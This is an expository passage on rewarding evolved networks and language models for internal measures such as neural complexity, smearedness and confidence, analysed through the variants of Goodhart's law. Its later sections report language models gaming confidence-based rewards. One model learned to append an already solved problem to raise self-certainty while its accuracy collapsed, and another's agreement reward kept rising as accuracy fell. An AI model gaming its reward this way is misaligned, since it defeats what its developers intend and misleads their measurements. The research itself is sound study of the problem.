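The smearedness and predictive-information experiments both kept the task score in selection. Larry Yaeger left the task score out in Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem where agents see their surroundings as a row of pixels and can move, turn, eat, mate and attack. The agents normally evolve without a fitness function, because those that find food and mates leave more offspring.

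Yaeger and Sporns, in *Evolution of Neural Structure and Complexity in a Computational Ecology*, had measured the neural complexity of these agents, which is high when neurons behave differently but still depend on one another. For a network X with neurons x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | all other neurons), summed over all neurons i.

Eight on/off neurons with independent random states have a complexity of 8 − 8 = 0 bits. Eight copies of one random bit have 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If seven neurons are random and the eighth is on whenever an odd number of those seven are on, complexity is 7 − 0 = 7 bits, because any seven neurons determine the remaining one. This network scores highly even though what it computes may be of no use to the agent.

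Complexity rose significantly as the Polyworld agents evolved, so Yaeger and Sporns proposed selecting for it directly. There was some evidence that this could work. Sporns and Lungarella had evolved a simulated robotic arm for maximum complexity, and it learned to grasp a moving block as well as an arm evolved for grasping.

In *How evolution guides complexity*, Yaeger (2009) bred Polyworld agents for the complexity of their neural networks. When an agent died, the program calculated its network's complexity over its whole life. It bred new agents only from the most complex agents so far, typically the top 30. In the run that Yaeger plots, complexity reached about 0.9, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 under natural selection. But after about 6,000 time steps, most agents were turning in tight circles and ignoring food and one another. Later, their behaviour became more varied, but they still didn't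 look for food, and Yaeger saw no sign that they sought mates.

He attributes the circling to its effect on the agents' vision. As an agent spins, its view changes constantly, but neighbouring pixels and successive images remain related. This varied but structured input raises complexity throughout the network. The robotic arm could raise its complexity only by attending to the block, because everything else around it was empty or random. In Polyworld, barriers, food and other agents offered many other sources of structured input.

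The experiment selected agents on the complexity measure alone and used a small number of runs. Starvation did not eliminate the behaviour, because an agent that starved could still have offspring if its network was complex enough. The experiment therefore shows which behaviour the measure favours when no other selection pressure opposes it. If the measure were a bonus added to a task score, whether the behaviour persisted would depend on how much it lowered task performance and how large the bonus was.

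Yaeger also found that the link between complexity and good behaviour depends on how the networks evolved. He paired each of ten normal simulations with a control in which births and deaths happened at the same times but to randomly chosen agents. At first, complexity rose faster under natural selection, while the agents were learning to gather where food grew. The difference stopped being significant at about 4,000 time steps, and complexity under natural selection then levelled off in most runs. In the controls, it kept rising, overtook the normal runs at about 7,000 steps and ended higher, even though those agents never spread over the food patches as the others did.

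### Telling a harmful bonus from a slow one

In these cases, behaviour did not always improve when the internal measure rose. Similarly, Munn and Gallagher's walking robots became more modular as the bonus increased, but their task performance did not significantly improve. Researchers can detect this only if they record task performance separately from the bonus, because fitness includes the bonus and can rise even when the task score does not.

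However, a flat task score does not prove that the bonus is harmful. The main argument for a bonus is that it preserves memories before they become useful, so R should rise before performance even in a successful run. The bonus has failed if the task score never exceeds that of populations without it. These control populations should therefore run for the same number of generations and use the same number of tests.

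A control with random selection also helps show whether a bonus caused a measure to rise, because the measure can rise without any selection for it. Yaeger, Sporns and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Network Structure and Function*, found that even Polyworld networks under random selection had more tightly clustered connections than random networks of the same size. They attribute this to the way the genome encodes groups of neurons.

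If the bonus is too strong, the simplest remedy is to weaken it. Zahedi and colleagues tested several weights and found the smallest ones safest. In the modularity experiments, Ellefsen and colleagues got better results on the retina task when they applied the objective in only a quarter of comparisons. For R, the equivalent would be a bonus too small to outweigh a single correct decision, but Kirkpatrick did not vary the size of his bonus.

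Weakening the bonus is not enough if the best value lies between the extremes, as it may for smearedness. A weaker bonus for the maximum still pushes networks past the best value, though more slowly. Kirkpatrick's target formula addresses this, and MAP-Elites can suggest where to put the target. But he did not evolve new populations towards the values his map suggested. The best of many cells, or of five targets, will look better than it is, so only new runs with the chosen value can show how much of the gain is real.

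When the tests are noisy, researchers can also repeat them before trusting a map. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) evaluated an alternative that doesn't repeat tests, in which each cell holds a small population instead of a single network. The program uses the networks it has already tested to estimate how good the current ones are, so one lucky score counts for less. This made the stored solutions more stable, and their quality was competitive with that of methods that repeat tests.

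When a bonus speeds up learning but lowers final performance, the harm is easy to miss in a short experiment. If Zahedi and colleagues had stopped the pole-balancing task after 3,000 batches, even the 5% bonus would have looked useful. In the block game, by contrast, populations with the bonus for R were still ahead after 40,000 generations.

If a bonus improves early performance but lowers final performance, a researcher can withdraw it late in the run. Zahedi and colleagues kept their bonus constant because they wanted agents to keep exploring indefinitely. After seeing the results, they recommended reducing it over time but did not test this. When Forbes and colleagues reduced a bonus over time in Montezuma's Revenge, scores collapsed, perhaps because points in that game are too rare to sustain what the agents had learned. In evolution, the outcome would likewise depend on whether the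 task already rewards the ability that the bonus helped produce.

In Markov Brains, withdrawing the bonus before the motors depend on the memory gate would probably destroy the memory that the bonus was meant to protect. If mutations break an unused gate in one copy out of ten, as in the earlier example, a line of descent has only about a 0.5% chance of keeping the gate intact for 50 generations after the bonus ends.

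Researchers could use the same decay to test whether the bonus was helping with the task. They could copy each population at generation 10,000, keep the bonus in only one copy, and compare the copies' task performance at generation 20,000. If R fell in the copy without the bonus but task performance held steady or improved, the lost information had been useless to the task. If both fell, the bonus was probably still supporting something the task needed. Because the copies share their first 10,000 generations, the test would take only 50% more computation than a single run.

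## How selection on an imperfect measure fails

An internal measure is a proxy for the ability that a researcher wants a network to have, and selection can make it a worse guide to that ability in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In plainer terms, these are noise, extremes, mistaken causation and gaming.

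| Kind | What goes wrong | Case from evolved networks | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The highest scores contain the luckiest errors | A program that estimates R from a few games favours networks whose R it overestimates | Selection |
| Extremes | The measure follows the goal only within its usual range | When Yaeger bred Polyworld agents for very high neural complexity, most turned in circles and ignored food | Selection |
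| Mistaken causation | Raising the measure does not raise the goal, although the two usually rise together | A connection cost raised both modularity and performance, but a direct bonus for modularity did not significantly improve walking | A change that acts on the measure or on one of its causes |
| Gaming | An agent with other aims manipulates the measure | No clear case; the nearest is networks that apparently altered their own sensor readings | An agent that understands the measure, or at least responds to it for its own ends |

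Selecting for extreme values can fail in two ways. First, a researcher may have oversimplified the relationship between the measure and performance after seeing only part of it. For example, performance might rise with R until a network holds everything the task requires and then level off, but someone who had studied only poor networks would see a straight line. Second, the relationship itself may change beyond some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was designed for.

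Mistaken causation can occur even when the original relationship is certain, because the intervention breaks it. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without improving learning. Adding an unconnected pair of swapping nodes to a block-catcher raises the approximate Φ in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned scoring model, gives the example of a scorer that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. The paper predicts that the result will look much like noise, since the answers get longer but no better.

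Gaming is different because it requires a second party with aims of its own. The same study judged that its models were not capable enough to do this. A block-catcher can't game R in this sense either, because it has no access to its own R and no aims concerning it.

### Exploits that nobody intends

Evolution can still find the tricks that a cheat would use. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that neither intention nor awareness is necessary. Their article, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published together with a set of commentaries, opens with the French colonial government of Hanoi. In 1902, it paid for dead rats and later for rat tails, whereupon people began to breed rats. The residents knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues think the same pressure arises wherever two conditions hold:

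- Feedback based on the proxy has consequences, through either incentives or selection.
- The system is complex enough for some causes to affect the proxy and the goal differently.

Both conditions hold for a block-catcher with a bonus for R. A gate that stores the block's direction raises R whether or not that information reaches the motors, but it improves task performance only when the motors receive it. A better connection from an existing memory to the motors may improve only performance. The bonus shifts selection towards both kinds of gate, possibly at the expense of better connections. Random mutation will eventually produce whichever change raises R most easily.

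On this view, Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between mistaken causation and gaming matters less than it seems. John and colleagues call the two functionally equivalent because they differ only in how the proxy is optimized. This is persuasive for evolved networks, since mutations build new networks and so act as interventions, even though nobody plans them. But the distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because a researcher can keep a measure secret from an agent that would game it, but secrecy does nothing against mutation and selection.

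John and colleagues describe a pressure towards failure that other pressures can hold in check. A proxy may be so directly caused by the goal that nothing can fake it, or it may inflate but remain informative. Failure is also more limited when whoever uses the proxy is under selection too. In an evolving population, the task score supplies much of the opposing pressure, which is why removing it was so damaging in Polyworld.

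In a commentary published alongside John and colleagues, Jonathan Bartlett objects that they confuse natural selection with intentional selection. A person can choose a step because it will be useful later, but natural selection responds only to present function. Bartlett adds that selection only eliminates or rewards what already exists.

The objection applies less to internal bonuses than to peacocks, because a bonus combines foresight with selection. The researcher predicts that memory will be useful, and the program then selects for it without foresight. If the prediction is wrong, the selection step does not correct the error. Bartlett goes too far when he writes that natural selection works against anything not presently functional, because selection neither favours nor opposes a neutral mutation. He is right that selection needs a source of new variants, but John and colleagues allow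 for this by including random mutation.

John and colleagues concede that they have no formal model of their general mechanism, but the mathematics is well developed for noise and some extreme cases.

### How much of a high score is luck

Let the proxy be

M = G + e,

where G is the goal and e is an error independent of G. Suppose both follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 1.7% of candidates then have an M of 3 or more. For a candidate with an M of exactly 3, the expected G is 1.5. The goal and the error enter the sum in the same way and have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half.

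If the spreads differ, the goal's share depends on the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)).

An M of 3 gives an expected G of 2.4 if the error's standard deviation is half that of the goal, but 0.6 if it is twice that of the goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this shortfall unavoidable for any inexact measure, but selection still helps, since 1.5 is well above the average of 0. The correlation between M and G can be misleading, because it can fall sharply among the selected candidates even when selecting them was worthwhile. It is 0.71 across all candidates and only 0.31 among those with an M above 3, yet those candidates have an average G of 1.75.

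*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes noise as the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. If every candidate's error has the same spread, the correction halves all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The correction helps when some measurements are more accurate than others. Suppose one network has an M of 3 with an error variance of 3, and another has an M of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values of G are 0.75 and 1.6, so the second network should be selected despite its lower score. *Embedded Agency* describes failures at extremes as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

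Large errors need not be as rare as a Gaussian distribution makes them. Suppose the error has the density

f(e) = 2 / (π(1 + e²)²).

Its standard deviation is still 1, but it has a heavier tail, so an error above 6 occurs about once in 1,000 draws instead of once in a billion. Numerical integration gives the following values.

| Selected value of M | Expected G, Gaussian error | Expected G, heavy-tailed error |
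|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

At an M of 3, the expected G is almost the same under both kinds of error, so a researcher who looked only at ordinary scores could not tell which kind applied. With the heavy-tailed error, half of the gain is gone at an M of 6, and for very large M the expected G returns to 0, the same as with no selection. With Gaussian errors, an M of 6 most likely comes from a goal of 3 and an error of 3, because two moderately rare values together are far more probable than one extreme value. With the heavy tail, a single huge error is more likely, and it provides almost no information about G.

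### Strong, weak and benign outcomes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome of heavy optimization depends critically on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They define four outcomes by what happens as selection pushes M towards its upper limit:

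| Outcome | Correlation between M and G among the selected | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi introduce the error, ξ, with the equation G = M + ξ, but their results use M = G + ξ, the same form as above. The choice of equation matters if the error is assumed to be independent of the variable it is added to. If G were M plus an error independent of M with an average of 0, the expected G for an M of 3 would be 3, with no shortfall.

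The heavy-tailed example in the table counts as weak under these definitions because G returns to its average, not its minimum. But "weak" understates the loss, since going from an M of 3 to an M of 6 halves the expected value of G. Stopping earlier would have given a better result.

For a strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The error has a heavy tail with a shape b and a scale η, and for large m they find

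E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

If η is 1 and b is 3, selecting values of M above 30 leaves an expected goal of about 1/900. Raising b to 4, which makes the tail lighter, reduces the expected goal to about 1/27,000. A lighter tail makes this outcome worse, the reverse of what happens with independent errors, because an error this large requires a tiny G, and G has to be even smaller when the tail is lighter.

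Something similar could happen when a Markov Brain has a high smearedness because its hidden nodes are filled with copies of one fact. The error is then large because the copies take up nodes that could have stored other facts.

The Gaussian case is benign. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), then for large m

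E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0, this is m/2, which grows without limit even though the correlation between M and G among the selected falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for goals that vary more than the error, and some condition of this kind is necessary. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so selecting for M lowers G although both tails are light. But M and G are then negatively correlated before any optimization, and a researcher could see that in advance.

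Selection on an imperfect measure can still improve the goal. A very high score requires a high value of the goal, a large error, or both. If extreme errors are as rare as extreme values of the goal, or rarer, selection can't keep raising the score through error alone and has to raise the goal as well. When the goal and the error are independent, Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of earlier results lists no Goodhart effect if the goal has the heavy tail and the error the light one. So the measure's correlation with the goal in ordinary cases doesn't determine whether selection will fail.

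In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) applied these results to AI training. They defined the error as ξ = M − G, where M is the training objective and G is what the developer really intends. They argue that M and G differ because nobody can specify human preferences exactly and because data, computing power and model size are limited. Avoiding the strong outcome would require ξ to have a thinner tail than G. They consider this unlikely for general-purpose systems, where the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the objective leaves open. They call for a principled limit on optimization because nobody can calculate in advance where more of it starts to do harm.

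They acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific distributions. Their claim that a strong outcome is the "plausible default" when the tail is unknown rests on an argument about complexity, not on the mathematics. An independent heavy-tailed error produces only the weak outcome, so their conclusion also requires large errors to occur alongside low values of the goal. Their argument about the breaking point is weaker for a block-catcher, because the researcher can play all 64 games without the bonus and see whether performance is falling.

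### When stronger selection slows evolution

All these results concern a single round of selection. Evolution repeats the process, and the parents chosen in one generation determine what the next has to work with. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, first posted their model in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Each generation has two steps:

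1. Each of K parents has N/K offspring. An offspring inherits its parent's genetic fitness plus a random mutation X. Its visible trait is its own genetic fitness plus a random noise Y.
2. The K offspring with the highest visible traits become the next parents. They pass on their genetic fitness but not their noise.

Both X and Y follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a heavier tail than the bell curve. The ratio μ is the spread of the mutations divided by the spread of the noise, so a small μ means a noisy trait. Selection is stronger when K is smaller. Talyigás and colleagues express its strength as

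γ = log K / log N,

so that K = N^γ. One might expect the population to improve fastest with the smallest K. Instead, they find a threshold. With k as the largest whole number not above 1/μ,

γ_c = k/(k + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − kμ)).

Above γ_c, stronger selection speeds up adaptation. Below it, stronger selection slows adaptation down. The speed, in units of log N per generation, is

v = 1 − γ, if γ is above γ_c,

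v = 2γ / (k(2 − (k + 1)μ)), if γ is below γ_c.

If the noise is three times as widely spread as the mutations, then μ is 1/3, k is 3, and γ_c = 3/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 1/2. In a population of 10,000, the best number of parents is 10,000^(1/2), or 100, which gives a speed of 0.5. The speed falls to 0.25 with 1,000 parents, because selection is too weak, and also with ten, because selection is too strong.

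| Spread of the noise relative to mutations | Threshold γ_c | Best number of parents out of 10,000 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1/4 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 2 times | 1/3 | about 22 | 0.67 |
| 3 times | 1/2 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 9/11 | about 1,900 | 0.18 |

If the noise is less widely spread than the mutations, the threshold is zero, and the strongest selection works best.

The slowdown occurs because even the genetically best offspring needs luck to pass a very high cut-off. Suppose the offspring with the best genome has a 2% chance of being lucky enough to pass, and 1,000 others with slightly worse genomes have a 1% chance each. About ten of the others will pass, but the best one probably won't. When more parents are selected, the cut-off is low enough for the best genome to pass without luck. Talyigás and colleagues call these two regimes selection of the luckiest and selection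 of the fittest. In a very large population, the best genome is almost never chosen when the number of parents is below the threshold, and almost always chosen when it is above.

Strong selection also reduces diversity. Below the threshold, two random members of the population share an ancestor an estimated 1/μ generations back, which is only three generations in the worked example. Above the threshold, this number grows with log N.

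Talyigás and colleagues proved the threshold and the speeds for a simplified version of the model with an infinitely large population and Laplace distributions. They connect this version to finite populations by a heuristic argument and simulation, although the connection has been proved rigorously for a related model. The speeds approach their limits very slowly as N grows, so the formula is only a rough guide for a typical block-catching experiment with 100 networks.

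Their simulations of populations of 100,000, with Gaussian mutations and noise, also show an intermediate optimum. Calling Gaussian errors benign can therefore mislead, because although a higher score always means a higher expected goal value within one round, picking only the very highest scorers can still slow progress over many rounds.

### A fitness with two terms

None of these models contains both a task score and an internal bonus, so what they imply for such a fitness is extrapolation. A small Gaussian model makes the implications concrete. Let G be the performance that a network's descendants can reach. The present task score is T = G + e₁, the internal measure is B = G + e₂, and fitness is

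F = T + wB,

where w is the weight of the bonus. Suppose that G and e₁ have a standard deviation of 1, that e₂ has one of 2, and that all three are independent. The internal measure is then the poorer guide. The table gives the expected G of a network whose fitness is two standard deviations above average.

| Weight of the bonus, w | Expected G |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.49 |
| 0.67 | 1.41 |
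| 1 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.05 |

Even a poor measure improves selection if its weight is small, because its errors partly cancel those of the task score. The best weight is Var(e₁)/Var(e₂), here 1/4. The benefit disappears at a weight of 2/3, and any larger weight makes selection worse. These figures are exact given the assumptions, but the assumption that the two errors are independent is doubtful because a program usually calculates both scores from the same games.

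When the task score has no error, the best weight on the bonus is zero. A deterministic block-catcher that plays all 64 games has an exact score for its present performance, so a bonus can't improve that estimate. It can help only by carrying information about future performance, such as whether the network has an unused memory. If the program draws only 16 games, the task score is noisy too, and the best weight in the model is larger. This fits Kirkpatrick's finding that R made up for playing fewer games.

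How the program combines the bonus with the task score determines how heavy the tail of the error can be. Multiplying the task score by a factor between 1 and 2 is the same as adding a term between 0 and 0.69 to the logarithm of fitness. An error in that term can't be extreme, so even a full bonus can't outweigh four correct decisions in the 64-game task. A smearedness bonus that is added to the score has no such limit. The number of pairs of nodes grows roughly with the square of the network's size, so a larger network can get a larger bonus for useless copies.

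Even a bounded bonus can dominate selection late in a run. The first formula for the expected goal applies again if G is the task term, e is the bonus term and the two are independent. Early on, when networks differ widely in performance, the task term might have twice the spread of the bonus term. In that case, 80% of an average lead in log fitness comes from the task. Once nearly all the networks perform well, the task term may have only half the spread of the bonus term, and the task's share drops to 20%. The bonus is the same size throughout, but it now accounts for the other 80%. It can then favour a slightly worse performer, unlike a potential-based reward, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

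The fittest-versus-luckiest model gives another reason to adjust the number of parents along with the weight. Suppose 10,000 networks evolve with noise twice as widely spread as the mutations, and the researcher picks the ideal number of parents, 22, which gives a speed of 0.67. A bonus based on a badly estimated measure then raises the noise to three times the spread of the mutations. With 22 parents, the population is now below the threshold and its speed falls to 0.33, whereas 100 parents would give a speed of 0.5. This model applies less closely to evolving networks than the Gaussian one does, because block-catching experiments choose parents by lottery and most mutations to a network either do nothing or do harm.

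The model also leaves out what may be the greatest danger of an internal bonus, which is that a circuit can raise R without helping the motors and be inherited. Offspring receive the circuit along with the advantage it brings, further mutations can enlarge it, and it can spread through the whole population. The model includes only noise that is new in every generation. Selecting a lucky parent wastes places in the next generation, but its offspring have only ordinary luck.

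A researcher can distinguish luck from an inherited flaw by testing the selected networks again on new games. In the Gaussian example, networks chosen for an M of 3 would average 1.5 on a second test, because the luck does not repeat. If the measure falls like this, more games per network or more parents would help. If it stays high while task performance lags, more testing won't help, and the researcher has to change the measure or lower its weight.

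## Rewarding language models for their internal signals

Since 2025, researchers have tested internal rewards on language models, the networks behind chatbots. To write each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If nearly all the probability falls on one token, researchers call the model confident. Several groups have rewarded models for confidence and checked whether the models then solved more problems.

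Most of them used gradient-based reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program scores them, and a gradient step makes the better-scoring answers more probable. This method has no population from which a useful mutation could disappear by chance, so the main argument for R-augmentation doesn't apply. The internal reward is also usually the whole reward, as in Yaeger's Polyworld experiment, rather than a bonus added to a task score. The risk of proxy failure still applies, because training can raise the measure without improving performance on the task.

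### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a measure called self-certainty. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σ log(V × pᵢⱼ), summed over all positions i and all tokens j,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. If all tokens are equally likely, self-certainty is zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

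Self-certainty has no upper limit, but the training method uses it only to compare answers to the same problem. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and the program subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Even an extreme answer can therefore score at most about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state.

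Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on 7,500 maths problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maths (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Harder maths (MATH500) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
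| Reasoning about programs (CRUXEval-O) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

In maths, rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. Its advantage in programming is less robust. Without the drift penalty, the model trained on self-certainty scored only 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, less than before training. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the two rewards produced nearly the same LiveCodeBench scores.

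Zhao and colleagues also tried something closer to an internal bonus, giving self-certainty and correctness equal weight. The model scored 63.2% on MATH500 and 81.7% on GSM8K, compared with 63.6% and 83.6% when rewarded for correctness alone. Using the rewards one after the other worked better. The model scored 67.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the problems with the self-certainty reward and a second with the correctness reward, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the correctness reward. The difference is only 14 problems out of 500, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds, it supports Zahedi and colleagues' advice to reduce a bonus over time.

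### Why confidence helps on some problems and harms on others

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the effect with a related reward. The model answers a problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns 1 point. Let p be the probability of the most common answer. If training fully optimises this reward in each round, the new probability is

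p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p),

where k is larger when the drift penalty is weaker. Each round multiplies the odds of the most common answer by k.

Suppose that k is 3 and that a problem has two possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 60% and 40%.

| Round | Average reward | Accuracy if the likelier answer is right | Accuracy if the likelier answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
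| 1 | 0.82 | 82% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 98% | 2% |

A model rewarded for confidence might start by choosing between two answers to each of 100 problems, giving the likelier one 60% of the time. If the likelier answer is right for 70 of the problems, training raises accuracy from 54% towards 70%. If it is right for only 40, training lowers accuracy from 48% towards 40%. The reward rises in the same way in both cases, so confidence is a useful reward only where the model's likeliest answer is usually right already.

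Real training moves only part of the way in each update, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer still approaches 1 if it rises with every update and that answer stays the same. They also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its existing top answer.

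*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, also states that the value of these rewards depends on how closely confidence tracks correctness. It adds that different measures of confidence can rank answers differently.

### Early gains that reverse

Some of the early improvement has little to do with reasoning. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 7,500 problems, using self-certainty and two rewards for low entropy. With self-certainty, the MATH500 score of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 updates, then fell to 45.4% by update 80.

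They sorted this model's answers by whether the result was right and whether it was in the required format. Before training, 67 of about 500 answers had the wrong format, although 31 of those contained the right result. After 20 updates, only three had the wrong format. The number of right answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, but the number of right answers in any format fell from 291 to 289. The whole gain therefore came from formatting. By update 40, the number of right answers in any format had dropped to 261. (The paper prints 235, but its own figures add up to 261.)

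Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" tend to appear where the next token is uncertain, so a reward for confidence makes them rarer. In one example, a smaller model had to find the remainder of a polynomial division. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with an entropy reward, it solved the problem cleanly. After 80, it made a mistake in the last addition and answered −5x + 3 without checking.

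Not every model got worse. A model already trained on a lot of maths improved from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500 over 80 updates when rewarded for self-certainty. Another model with 4 billion weights, rewarded for low entropy at each token, improved from 59.1% to 78.8%, but its score on a harder competition test fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

Zhao and colleagues' better result is hard to reconcile with this decline. Both groups trained the same 3-billion-weight model on the same problems with the same drift penalty. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 61.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the problems, or about 59 updates, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model scored 49.6% after 60. The groups used different training software, and neither identified the cause.

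Longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that such settings mostly determine when the decline starts. The researchers varied four settings for five confidence rewards on about 17,000 problems, and performance eventually fell in nearly all the runs. Even with the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates. When models were rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

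Some of the failures follow from the formulas. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in an answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each give 0.90, but 100 such tokens give 0.37, so models learned to write answers that were too short. Rewards for low average entropy made answers longer, because a model can lower the average by adding repetitive text that is easy to predict. Rewards for self-certainty and for agreement with the most common answer failed more slowly.

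The two-answer example treats each problem separately, so it can't explain a collapse. In a real model, all problems share the same weights. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Scores on other tests improved even when the most common answer was wrong for nearly all of 32 training problems. Better formatting might also explain this improvement, but they did not test that.

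### A reward read from activations

A model's activations, the values its internal nodes take while it processes text, can contain information that its answers don't use. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to use this information to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as facts. The researchers, at the company Goodfire, worked with the language model Gemma 3 12B:

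1. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used web search to label claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict these labels from Gemma's activations.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction had fixed the error. The program multiplied this estimate by scores for legibility and staying on topic, and used the product as the reward.

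The three scores are multiplied, so a high probe score can't make up for unreadable text. If any score is zero, the whole reward is zero, which can't happen with Schossau and colleagues' multiplied bonus.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from its retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the answer, which reduced hallucinations in the text that followed. Much of the benefit doesn't require training, since the original model with the same probes and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%.

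The trained model's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not get its result by saying less. But Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the results, so its consistent mistakes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

Like R, the probes compare a network's internal state with facts about the world. Prasad and colleagues selected the best of 256 proposed corrections, once with the probes and once with Gemma's own written ratings. The probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information that its ratings did not reflect. This resembles the block-catcher whose memory is not yet connected to its motors. A bonus for R would reward a network for holding such information, whereas their reward goes to text that corrects the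 error.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text, so the model being trained could raise its reward only by writing differently. Afterwards, Prasad and colleagues checked whether the reward probes also worked on the trained model's own activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, and the success rate was essentially the same with either set of activations. They made this comparison for only one training run. Training on an internal detector can make it less reliable, and they leave open whether longer training would do so here.

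Calculating the reward with a frozen copy of the original model isn't always safe. When Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty this way, the model in training learned within about 100 updates to add an already solved problem to its answers. Its reward rose while its accuracy collapsed. Any predictable text can raise self-certainty, but the Goodfire probes were trained on labelled examples, and the separate score for staying on topic would have penalised an unrelated problem. These differences may explain why the outcomes differed, although nobody has compared the two rewards directly.

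### Random changes in place of gradients

Evolution strategies bring this research closer to neuroevolution. Reinforcement learning compares different answers from one network, while an evolution strategy compares slightly different networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. Each round has four steps:

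1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Score each copy on the task.
3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Change the original model using all the copies, then discard them.

If εₙ is the random change in copy n and Zₙ its adjusted score, the update from the old weights θ to the new weights θ′ is

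θ′ = θ + α × (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ,

where N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Suppose there are only two copies. One weight changes by +1.2 units in the first copy and by −0.8 in the second, and the first copy performs better, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, half of which is 1, so the original weight increases by α. The program never calculates a gradient and needs only one score per copy.

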